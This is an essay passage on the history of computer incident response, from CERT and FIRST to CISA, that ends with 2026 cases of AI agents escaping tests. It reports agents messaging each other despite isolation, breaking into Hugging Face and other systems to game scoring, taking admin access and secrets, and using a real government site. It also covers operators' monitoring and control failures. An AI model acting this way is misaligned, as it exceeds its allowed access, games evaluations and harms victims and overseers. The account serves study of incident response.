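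But the separation was not complete, since CERT's advisory included Oberman's analysis, which he had dated 16 October, the day CERT first heard of the worm. CERT and Livermore were therefore in contact early, and the other sites were probably more responsible for the failure to compare results. Berkeley and MIT had duplicated each other's work in much the same way a year earlier, before any response team existed.

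### From the CERT System to FIRST

Plans to connect the teams were already under way when the WANK worm appeared. CERT and NIST had held a workshop on incident response in July and August 1989. The 79 people who registered came from computer companies, security firms, research organisations, the armed services, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The worm gave them a concrete example of the harm poor coordination could cause.

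In 1990 CERT, nine US government agencies and the French part of SPAN formed the 11-member "CERT System". The members renamed it the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992 because the old name suggested a system centred on Pittsburgh. When NIST announced FIRST in March 1993, five of its 21 teams were from outside the United States, all from Europe.

FIRST gave its members a way to meet and exchange information, but it had no authority over them, just as CERT had none over universities. Kenneth van Wyk, an early CERT staff member, recalled that people spoke more openly at FIRST's small closed meetings than at its annual conference, and that much of the trust developed over dinner afterwards.

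### Why personal trust did not scale

Slayton and Clarke follow these teams from 1989 to 2005 and ask what happened when there were too many for everyone to know everyone else. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members: 42 from the United States, 13 from Europe, two from Australia, and one each from Israel and Mexico. Commercial teams were the largest group, with 23 members (39 percent). A FIRST task force worried that competition, or confidentiality agreements with paying customers, would keep commercial teams from cooperating.

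The members' first answer was a formal admission procedure. An existing member had to nominate each new team, and at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. The applicant had to explain whom it served, how to reach it, and how it protected its communications. By 1998 it also had to supply a public encryption key, which other teams could use to send it confidential messages and to check that messages sent in its name were genuine. Managers had no such way to check the patches of November 1988.

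Common standards for response teams followed in 1998. In June, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the Internet's technical standards, published guidance on what a team should tell the public about its authority, its policies and the incidents it handles. In December, CERT published a handbook for new teams, written with Dutch and German colleagues. A team could agree with the guidance and still behave badly, so somebody had to check how teams behaved.

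European teams set up a service to vet response teams after a more ambitious plan had failed. EuroCERT, a coordination centre for the whole region, ran from 1997 to 1999. Some teams wanted it only to pass on messages, others expected it to work on incidents, and several resented it as a competitor. Its narrower successor, Trusted Introducer, opened in September 2000. It listed teams it recognised as legitimate and, for a fee, accredited those that met its criteria. At the end of 2001 it had 55 listed teams and eight accredited ones. By 2006 it had 92 listed and 48 accredited.

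Fifteen teams from 12 Asian and Pacific economies founded a regional association, APCERT, in February 2003. Its steering committee accredited members itself, and it charged them no fee because incomes varied widely across the region. APCERT also translated between members' languages during incidents. From 2004, Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams practised together despite political tensions between their countries.

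Other regions joined FIRST late, with Japan and South Korea entering in 1998, South American teams in 2002 and African teams in 2010. When the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST took almost four days to combine its members' reports into one summary. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, a founder of the German academic team, remembered that "most of the global map was blank".

Attempts to automate the exchange of reports were less successful. In 2000, European teams began work on a standard format that computers could process. As more people contributed, they added so many options that two teams could both follow the standard and still be unable to use each other's data. Teams first had to agree in detail how to fill in the fields, so the format worked mainly between those that already trusted one another.

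Slayton and Clarke conclude that rules, accreditation and encryption partly replaced personal trust. A team could believe that a message from an unknown colleague was authentic, but it was less likely to share its most sensitive information with that colleague. Slayton and Clarke attribute the regional divisions to how the system grew, through friendships between neighbours and money from regional bodies, rather than to anything inherently local about repairing computers.

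Their evidence includes interviews with 17 early leaders of the field, most of whom helped build these institutions. It is good evidence of how the institutions arose, but it doesn't establish how much faster or better the response became. The network kept growing, and about a decade after the period they cover, Communications of the ACM reported 313 teams in 68 countries, including 72 in the United States. Scherlis regarded the large number as a success.

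### The focal point that GAO did not get

In its June 1989 report on the worm, GAO recommended that the President's science adviser coordinate an interagency group to set security policy for the whole Internet and give direction as well as advice. Neither CERT nor FIRST could set such policy or give direction. The group would include the agencies that funded the research networks, and would become part of whatever body came to manage the planned National Research Network. GAO chose the science adviser's office because it had led the planning of that network.

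GAO lists the recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented". The Office of Science and Technology Policy had not decided what to do, but it did not intend to follow the recommendation. It said any action would depend on a bill to create the new network, and Congress had not yet acted on the bill.

Individual agencies could act without such a group, and several did. The Energy Department had CIAC by the autumn of 1989, and NASA and the armed services set up their own teams. Each team looked after its own agency's networks. Civilian agencies later gained a shared team, the Federal Computer Incident Response Center (FedCIRC), which by 2000 was part of the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency.

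The government also named a focal point in May 1998, nine and a half years after the Morris worm, though for a narrower purpose than GAO had proposed. In Presidential Decision Directive 63, President Clinton made the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center responsible for warning about computer attacks. The centre also coordinated the federal response to incidents that affected key infrastructure.

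The ILOVEYOU worm tested the arrangement on 4 May 2000. It spread as an email attachment, sending itself to everyone in the recipient's address book. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock 2000), GAO's testimony to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later, reconstructed the morning's events. All times are Eastern.

- At about 3 a.m. a financial industry group warned its members.
- At 5:45 somebody in industry told the FBI's centre, which spent the next two hours trying to confirm the report.
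- At 7:40 two Defense Department sources confirmed that the worm was spreading, and the centre alerted FedCIRC and CERT.
- At about 8 FedCIRC began calling and faxing agencies.
- At about 11 the centre posted a short public alert. It did not publish advice on dealing with the worm until 10 that night.

The warning came too late for many agencies. Only two of the 20 that GAO spoke to had first heard of the worm from FedCIRC. Twelve learned of it from their own users, three from vendors, two from the news and one from colleagues in Europe. Seven of the 20 escaped widespread infection, mostly because they used different email software.

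The FBI's centre was cautious because antivirus companies were identifying 20 to 30 new viruses a day, most of them harmless or easily stopped. If it had passed on every report, it would soon have lost people's attention. But the centre's public alert came more than five hours after it received the first report, about as long as the wait for the first public alert in 1988. Naming a responsible office had given industry somebody to call but had not produced a quick public warning.

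Some older problems also returned. NASA had trouble sending warnings when its email failed, and officials admitted they rarely tested their backup channels. Several agencies blocked all messages containing the worm's name and so lost the emails explaining how to deal with it. By 6 p.m., CERT had received over 400 direct reports covering more than 420,000 hosts.

### Naming the leads, 2003 to 2018

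The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 and that year set up the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), modelled on CERT. US-CERT ran around the clock and at first mainly supported civilian federal agencies. CERT supplied much of the content for US-CERT's website and stopped publishing its own advisories in early 2004, when US-CERT's alert system absorbed them. Richard Pethia, who had run CERT from the start, told Communications of the ACM that federal agencies now did much of the front-line response. CERT helped if called, and concentrated on research, training and newly discovered flaws.

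It was still unclear who would direct a response that involved investigators, technical responders and intelligence agencies at once. President Obama addressed this on 26 July 2016 in Presidential Policy Directive 41, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination*. The directive applies its leadership arrangements to significant incidents, meaning those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. It divides federal work into three lines of effort that run at the same time:

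- Threat response is the investigation of the attack and its authors, including collecting evidence and looking for ways to disrupt them. The Justice Department leads, acting through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force.
- Asset response is technical help for the victim, such as closing the hole, limiting the damage and finding others at risk. The Department of Homeland Security leads, acting in 2016 through its National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, of which US-CERT was a part.
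- Intelligence support means analysing the threat and sharing what the government knows about it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads, acting through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center.

The lead agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for each significant incident and can bring in other agencies and affected companies. The group gave the government a way to deal with the conflict between repair and investigation, which Carlucci's letters of December 1988 had left open. The directive gives the two tasks different leads, who have to work out which comes first.

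DARPA announced CERT 34 days after Morris released his worm, and Obama signed the directive 27 years and almost nine months after the release. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, since the FBI's centre had been a federal focal point from 1998 and US-CERT had been responding to incidents from 2003. But the 2016 directive was the first document in which a president set out who would lead each part of the response to a major attack. The leads coordinated federal agencies and gained no power to command private companies.

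In November 2018 Congress turned a branch of the Department of Homeland Security into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which took over US-CERT's work and the department's role in asset response. CISA can issue directives that civilian federal agencies must obey, including orders to install a patch by a certain date. CERT never had that power. Most private companies can still ignore CISA's advice on patches, as they could CERT's.

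### Less money and fewer people

CISA shrank in 2025. In its budget request for the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration proposed to cut the agency's funding by about $495 million and its positions from 3,732 to 2,649. In its plan for the October 2025 government shutdown, the Department of Homeland Security counted 2,540 CISA employees, already below the proposed level, and expected 889 of them to keep working.

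Work outside CISA also depended on its money. The agency pays for the CVE programme, which gives each publicly known flaw a standard identifier so that teams can tell when they are discussing the same one. In April 2025 the programme's contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it.

The CERT Coordination Center remains at Carnegie Mellon, within the SEI's larger CERT Division. In the mid-2010s the division had about 250 people and a budget of $70 million, mostly from the US government, and CISA has since sponsored the centre's work on software flaws. A cut at CISA could therefore reduce CERT's capacity. CERT found other sponsors after DARPA, as its officials had expected in 1989, but the most important were still federal agencies.

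## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and who responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI realised the agents were its own a week after the attack ended. Two other cases came to light in the following months. One involved an Australian government website, and in the other, Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. In both cases, the AI developer learned of the intrusion long after it began.

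### How Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for other ways to get a passing score. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

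Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, connected several of them and flagged a break-in. Staff closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), Hugging Face had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the hack.

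The investigators first tried to analyse the record of the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines, and used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 events. The company estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. A smaller company without the hardware or staff would have had more difficulty, much like the sites without source code in 1988.

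Hugging Face also promised that a serious warning would reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The intrusion happened over a weekend, so an early warning may have gone unanswered until Monday.

The attack was already shrinking when Hugging Face shut it out. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. A summary of Hugging Face's later technical report, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Hugging Face's staff clearly contained the intrusion, but by then not all 700 agents were still attacking.

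The damage to customers was small. According to the company's later statement, quoted by Schneier, the agents read five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and some records of search queries. They also copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and many of its internal credentials, which made the clean-up much larger than the customer losses alone would have required.

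### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

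On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Responders found the next day that somebody had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, repaired it and told the vendor about the flaw. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI reported that leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Responders had treated the incident as a fault in one piece of software, when it was a sign of what the agents were doing.

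OpenAI's next relevant alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It was about agents in other test runs breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and contacted the company to have them replaced.

Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had just identified. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

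It is unclear when Hugging Face first saw the server's name, or whether anyone recognised it as OpenAI's. If the name was in the evidence by 16 July, a coordinator trusted by both companies might have connected the two earlier. But OpenAI did not yet know it had an incident to report, so the coordinator would have needed someone to report the alert of 27 June or the compromise that responders discovered on 5 July.

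OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the June alert shows that an alert is not enough. OpenAI's change to its procedures may matter more. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that examining agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

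### Which dates are right

Some accounts date the attack to 9–13 July and others to 11–13 July. The longer period comes from Hugging Face's technical report and includes the agents' escape from the test environment and their preparations on outside services. According to OpenAI's records, data from a Hugging Face production machine was first disclosed at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also gave Reuters 11 July as the start date. The intrusion into Hugging Face itself therefore lasted from 11 to 13 July.

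The companies' first contact is harder to date. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI wrote on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Reuters, citing Wolf and others, reported that the companies first communicated about the hack around 20 July. These accounts are mostly consistent if the first message was a routine customer enquiry. The technical report is probably the better source for the date of that message, since OpenAI had three more weeks to check its records.

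OpenAI named its own models as responsible for the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported it the same day. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary states that the truth emerged "weeks later during a conference talk", which is wrong about when OpenAI's role became public. The talk, at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, added details of how the agents had worked together and how early the trouble had started.

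OpenAI's first announcement was incomplete. It said the company's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which could suggest that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week, one of the main findings of the August report.

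### Who investigated

Each company investigated its own systems with outside help. Hugging Face worked with forensic specialists, and OpenAI used CrowdStrike, a security company it had retained to assist its lawyers. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

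METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. This corrected OpenAI's account. OpenAI had announced in July that the agents broke in to obtain test solutions, but they could already produce the answers. OpenAI staff looking only for stolen answers would have missed much of what the agents were trying to do.

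But METR did not investigate OpenAI's response, including OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The only explanation of why staff let the June run continue therefore comes from OpenAI, which wrote in August that it was still reviewing how it handled such incidents. OpenAI also set the dates the researchers could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report, although METR said it knew of no important redaction that the report did not mention. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside researchers had affected some decisions about the draft. After the Morris worm, by contrast, GAO's auditors examined the response for Congress and did not need an invitation from Cornell.

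The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The cases that became public this summer are therefore a small selection and may not be typical.

### An Australian agency learns from its inbox

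On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. Some accounts give the date as 19 June because it was already that day in Australia. The portal was not public, but TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie*, a Polish report that draws on the BBC, describes its data as non-sensitive. OpenAI later told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or login details.

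OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing its models' past activity. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company knew of the intrusion by 12 August. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to an address that staff checked once a day, and they read it on 11 September.

OpenAI had better opportunities to tell the government. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing The Guardian, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. OpenAI did not raise the matter at the meeting. On 28 July, in an update to its announcement about Hugging Face, it had promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly.

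In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and for how it had responded. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said staff had regarded the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. That is a normal way for an outside researcher to report a flaw, but OpenAI's own model had used this flaw to enter a government system, and the government needed to know about the intrusion as well as how to fix the server.

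Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident, citing a later intrusion in New South Wales, where it had informed the state government within 48 hours. He also supported a legal duty to report, which he thought would make clear what governments expected. Such a duty would not have prevented the delay in June and July, which was a failure of detection, but it might have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

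### Anthropic's tests and a British repeat

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly and that they dated back to April. One model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's and three to four months after the first of these tests.

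After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for similar intrusions into Australian government websites. Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at the company, told the Sydney hearing that the search found none. The search shows how useful complete records can be, but also that a company can hold evidence of an intrusion for months without anyone looking at it.

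The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then made a similar mistake. During one of its tests, an agent breached GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that the institute ran this test the week after the disclosure about Hugging Face. He thinks the institute could have avoided the incident by changing its methods immediately. The institute has since promised to watch every test in real time and to make sure it can stop the agents.

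The public warning had therefore not led even an expert government institute to change how it ran its tests. CERT had a similar problem with its advisories.

### From the event to the announcement

The table counts each interval from the start of the intrusion. For Anthropic, it counts from the earliest tests.

| Case | Detection | Attribution | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure |
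|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face: about 2 days; OpenAI: 8 days, through an alert about its own systems | 9 days | Hugging Face to law enforcement: within 5 days; OpenAI to Hugging Face: 9 days | Intrusion: 5 days; OpenAI's role: 10 days |
| Services Australia, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI: at most 55 days | At detection | 84 days | At most 102 days |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic: at most 4 months | At detection | Date unclear | 3 to 4 months |
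| Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | About 3 hours | Within days | Call to a government network centre: 11 hours | First public alert: 8½ hours |

The two-day figure for Hugging Face is an estimate. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday the 13th. The 102-day figure for Services Australia counts up to OpenAI's public apology.

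In 2026, the one organisation that found the intruder on its own detected it fastest. Detection took weeks or months when the developer had to find its own mistake. The Morris worm was easier to notice because it made computers unusable, which probably explains more of the difference between 1988 and 2026 than the skill of the people watching.

### Unable to stop the agents, or unaware of them?

The breach of Hugging Face does not meet the Institute for Security and Technology's definition of AI loss of control, under which the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the outcome. OpenAI did not know the attack was happening, so it made no attempt to stop it. When it found its agents inside its own systems, it was able to shut them down. This is consistent with the Institute's rating of the summer's breaches as Level 2 of 5.

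The shutdown was slow, however. More than five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. One group of agents ran on a different model and regained access using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down every use of the research model's family, but it then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. In August it was still building a company-wide tool to halt a given type of test.

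Martin is more doubtful that the operators were in control. He writes that nobody was watching in real time at OpenAI, Anthropic or the AI Security Institute, and that it is not clear anyone could have stopped the agents. Responders did stop the OpenAI runs on 19 July, which partly resolves that doubt, but only after the agents had done a good deal. There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic or the Institute. Martin also considers the real harm negligible or even zero, which is fair for the public but overlooks the work of replacing credentials and rebuilding machines.

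The operators in the Australian and Anthropic cases were also unaware of what their agents were doing. OpenAI did not learn of the portal for nearly two months, by which time there was probably no attack left to stop. Nobody had tested whether the operators could have stopped these agents, so the cases do not prove it either way.

As agents get faster, it matters less whether an operator is unable to stop them or unaware of what they are doing. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. An operator who learns of such an attack nine days later may still be able to switch the agents off, but it is too late to prevent what they have already done. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but nobody can be certain of taking back copied code or data. If the agents had tried to destroy the systems they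 entered, the result could have met the Institute's definition even though OpenAI could still turn its models off.

RAND's definition fits somewhat better, because human oversight failed to constrain the agents. But it also refers to possibly catastrophic results, and the results here were modest. All three cases appear to meet the much lower standard in the US Senate bill, since the systems operated beyond their intended scope.

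### What governments did

The FBI received Hugging Face's report but declined to comment on the incident, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. After OpenAI came forward, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Delangue had said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena for information about what had happened, and other states made their own requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents were no longer running by then.

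No government body appears to have coordinated the response. In its account of the response, OpenAI names its lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood and the affected companies. Hugging Face mentions law enforcement and private specialists. Neither company describes technical help from CISA, which leads the technical side of the federal response to significant incidents. The breach may not have counted as significant because the harm was limited. The two companies connected their investigations themselves, through a request to replace some passwords.

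In Australia, the email went to the victim, Services Australia, but according to Information Age the news took nine days to reach the government's coordinating bodies. The government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned the companies in October, though Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman did not attend. The committee could inquire into why OpenAI had waited, but its role did not include handling emergencies.

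In the British case, the operator was the government itself. Its AI Security Institute accepted responsibility and published an account of the incident. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, then called for real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected, and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

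## Who would respond to an AI loss of control today

By December 2026, a US company that found its AI agents loose on other people's computers could report this to half a dozen government offices, but none clearly had the job of stopping the agents. Most of the offices relied on voluntary cooperation, and the newest were still working out how to receive a report.

Which organization gets the first call depends on whether the victim or the AI's developer makes it. A victim can report the intruder to the FBI, as Hugging Face did, and ask CISA for technical help. The 2016 presidential directive divides the work this way. The victim doesn't need to know that the intruder is an AI agent. A developer that discovers the intruder is its own agent has a harder time choosing whom to call, because the established teams mostly deal with people who attack or misuse AI systems.

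### Teams for attacks on AI

The closest thing to a CERT for AI is the AI Security Incident Response Team, which CERT's home, the Software Engineering Institute, announced in November 2023. Its staff take reports of flaws in AI systems and attacks on them, and coordinate repairs, much as CERT does for ordinary software. They could probably help with escaped agents too, since they know whom to contact when an agent has broken into somebody's product. But they have no power to make a developer end a test.

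The institute also runs VINCE, an online platform where people who find software flaws work with the vendors who must fix them. In 2026 the government attached a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to it. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), CISA and the Treasury built Gold Eagle under an executive order of 2 June to check and sort the growing number of flaws that AI models find. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes participation as voluntary. If an agent escaped through an unknown flaw, Gold Eagle could help get the flaw patched, but someone else would have to deal with the agent.

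CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025 is closer to an emergency procedure. It gives companies a checklist of what to tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and explains how CISA will share the information. CISA wrote it after two tabletop exercises with industry in 2024, so its staff had some practice at these exchanges. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share such information. In November 2026, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the Act was due to expire the following month. If it lapsed, companies' lawyers would have another reason to delay contacting CISA.

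In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asked NIST to work AI into the standards that incident response teams use, and CISA to revise its response playbooks for federal agencies. It also asked the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center for operators of critical infrastructure. NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on AI incidents in October 2026, though probably more because of that summer's breaches than because of the plan.

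The planned information centre has the same name as a private body. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025) announced the private body's launch at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. That launch is not evidence that the department carried out its part of the plan.

Other federal work was still preparatory. Michael Duffy, the government's acting chief information security officer, said in October that agencies' security chiefs were preparing their second government-wide tabletop exercise, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. "We don't have the time to quickly pivot when something happens," he said. On 8 October, two House Democrats reintroduced a bill to create an AI security task force inside CISA. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*, the task force would review, advise and brief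 Congress, and CISA would have a year after enactment to set it up.

### California's legal duty to report

California has made reporting compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

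The Act requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so it is debatable whether that rule would have applied.

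The Office of Emergency Services regularly handles urgent calls about fires and earthquakes. Under the Act, it also receives reports about AI and, from 2027, summarises them each year without naming the companies. The Act does not give it the power to order a developer to shut anything down.

### The federal steps of autumn 2026

On 4 October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI. Clayton's remit includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

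*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that a minor incident prompted the Force's first action. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the incident. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

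The Force responded by telling AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned, as quoted in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force did not specify a penalty. CNA calls it a group of advisers, so any penalty would presumably have to come from an agency with the power to impose one.

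At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and began a 120-day period to advise on AI policy. If the period runs from that meeting, it ends in mid-February 2027. The Force also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official and the Force's vice-chair, to design a process for developers to report incidents. Four weeks later he was still describing progress on it.

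NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on 16 October. As Hoefer summarises it, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Developers can report both to the three agencies. The agencies also want them to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

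This definition fits the events of 2026 much better than the older ones. Under the October guidance, the unauthorised messages and internet access that OpenAI noticed in late May would probably have been reportable on their own. But staff would still have had to recognise what they were seeing, which OpenAI's responders failed to do in early July.

The agencies also exclude cases in which an outsider caused the behaviour, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. This distinction is sensible for statistics, but in the first hours a developer may not know whether its agent misbehaved on its own or somebody directed it, so the same office ought to take both kinds of report.

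The Justice Department created a task force of its own on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it targets foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters. An AI agent with no criminal behind it would not clearly fit that remit.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also signed the White House accord of September, which is not legally binding. Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring, among other things, whether its models "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for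 these controls are due by 31 January 2027, when a committee of each company's board should also have met to review compliance. These measures may catch an escape earlier, but they concern supervision inside the companies, and the published milestones do not cover whom an auditor should call if an escape happens at night.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

If an AI agent crosses a border, the government on the other side may mistake it for a deliberate attack. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "SI" where Beijing writes "AI".

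In November the US and China were still setting up the channel. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said it would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents with its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defined an "incident" and "who sits at each end". When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which does not mention the channel in its account of the meeting.

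Even a working channel would depend on someone inside each country alerting its government first. Washington could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents in July, because OpenAI did not know where they were.

The table sets out how these arrangements stood in late 2026. The last column mentions exercises only where an organiser has described one.

| Body or arrangement | Whom it serves | What triggers it | Powers | Staff and exercises |
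|---|---|---|---|---|
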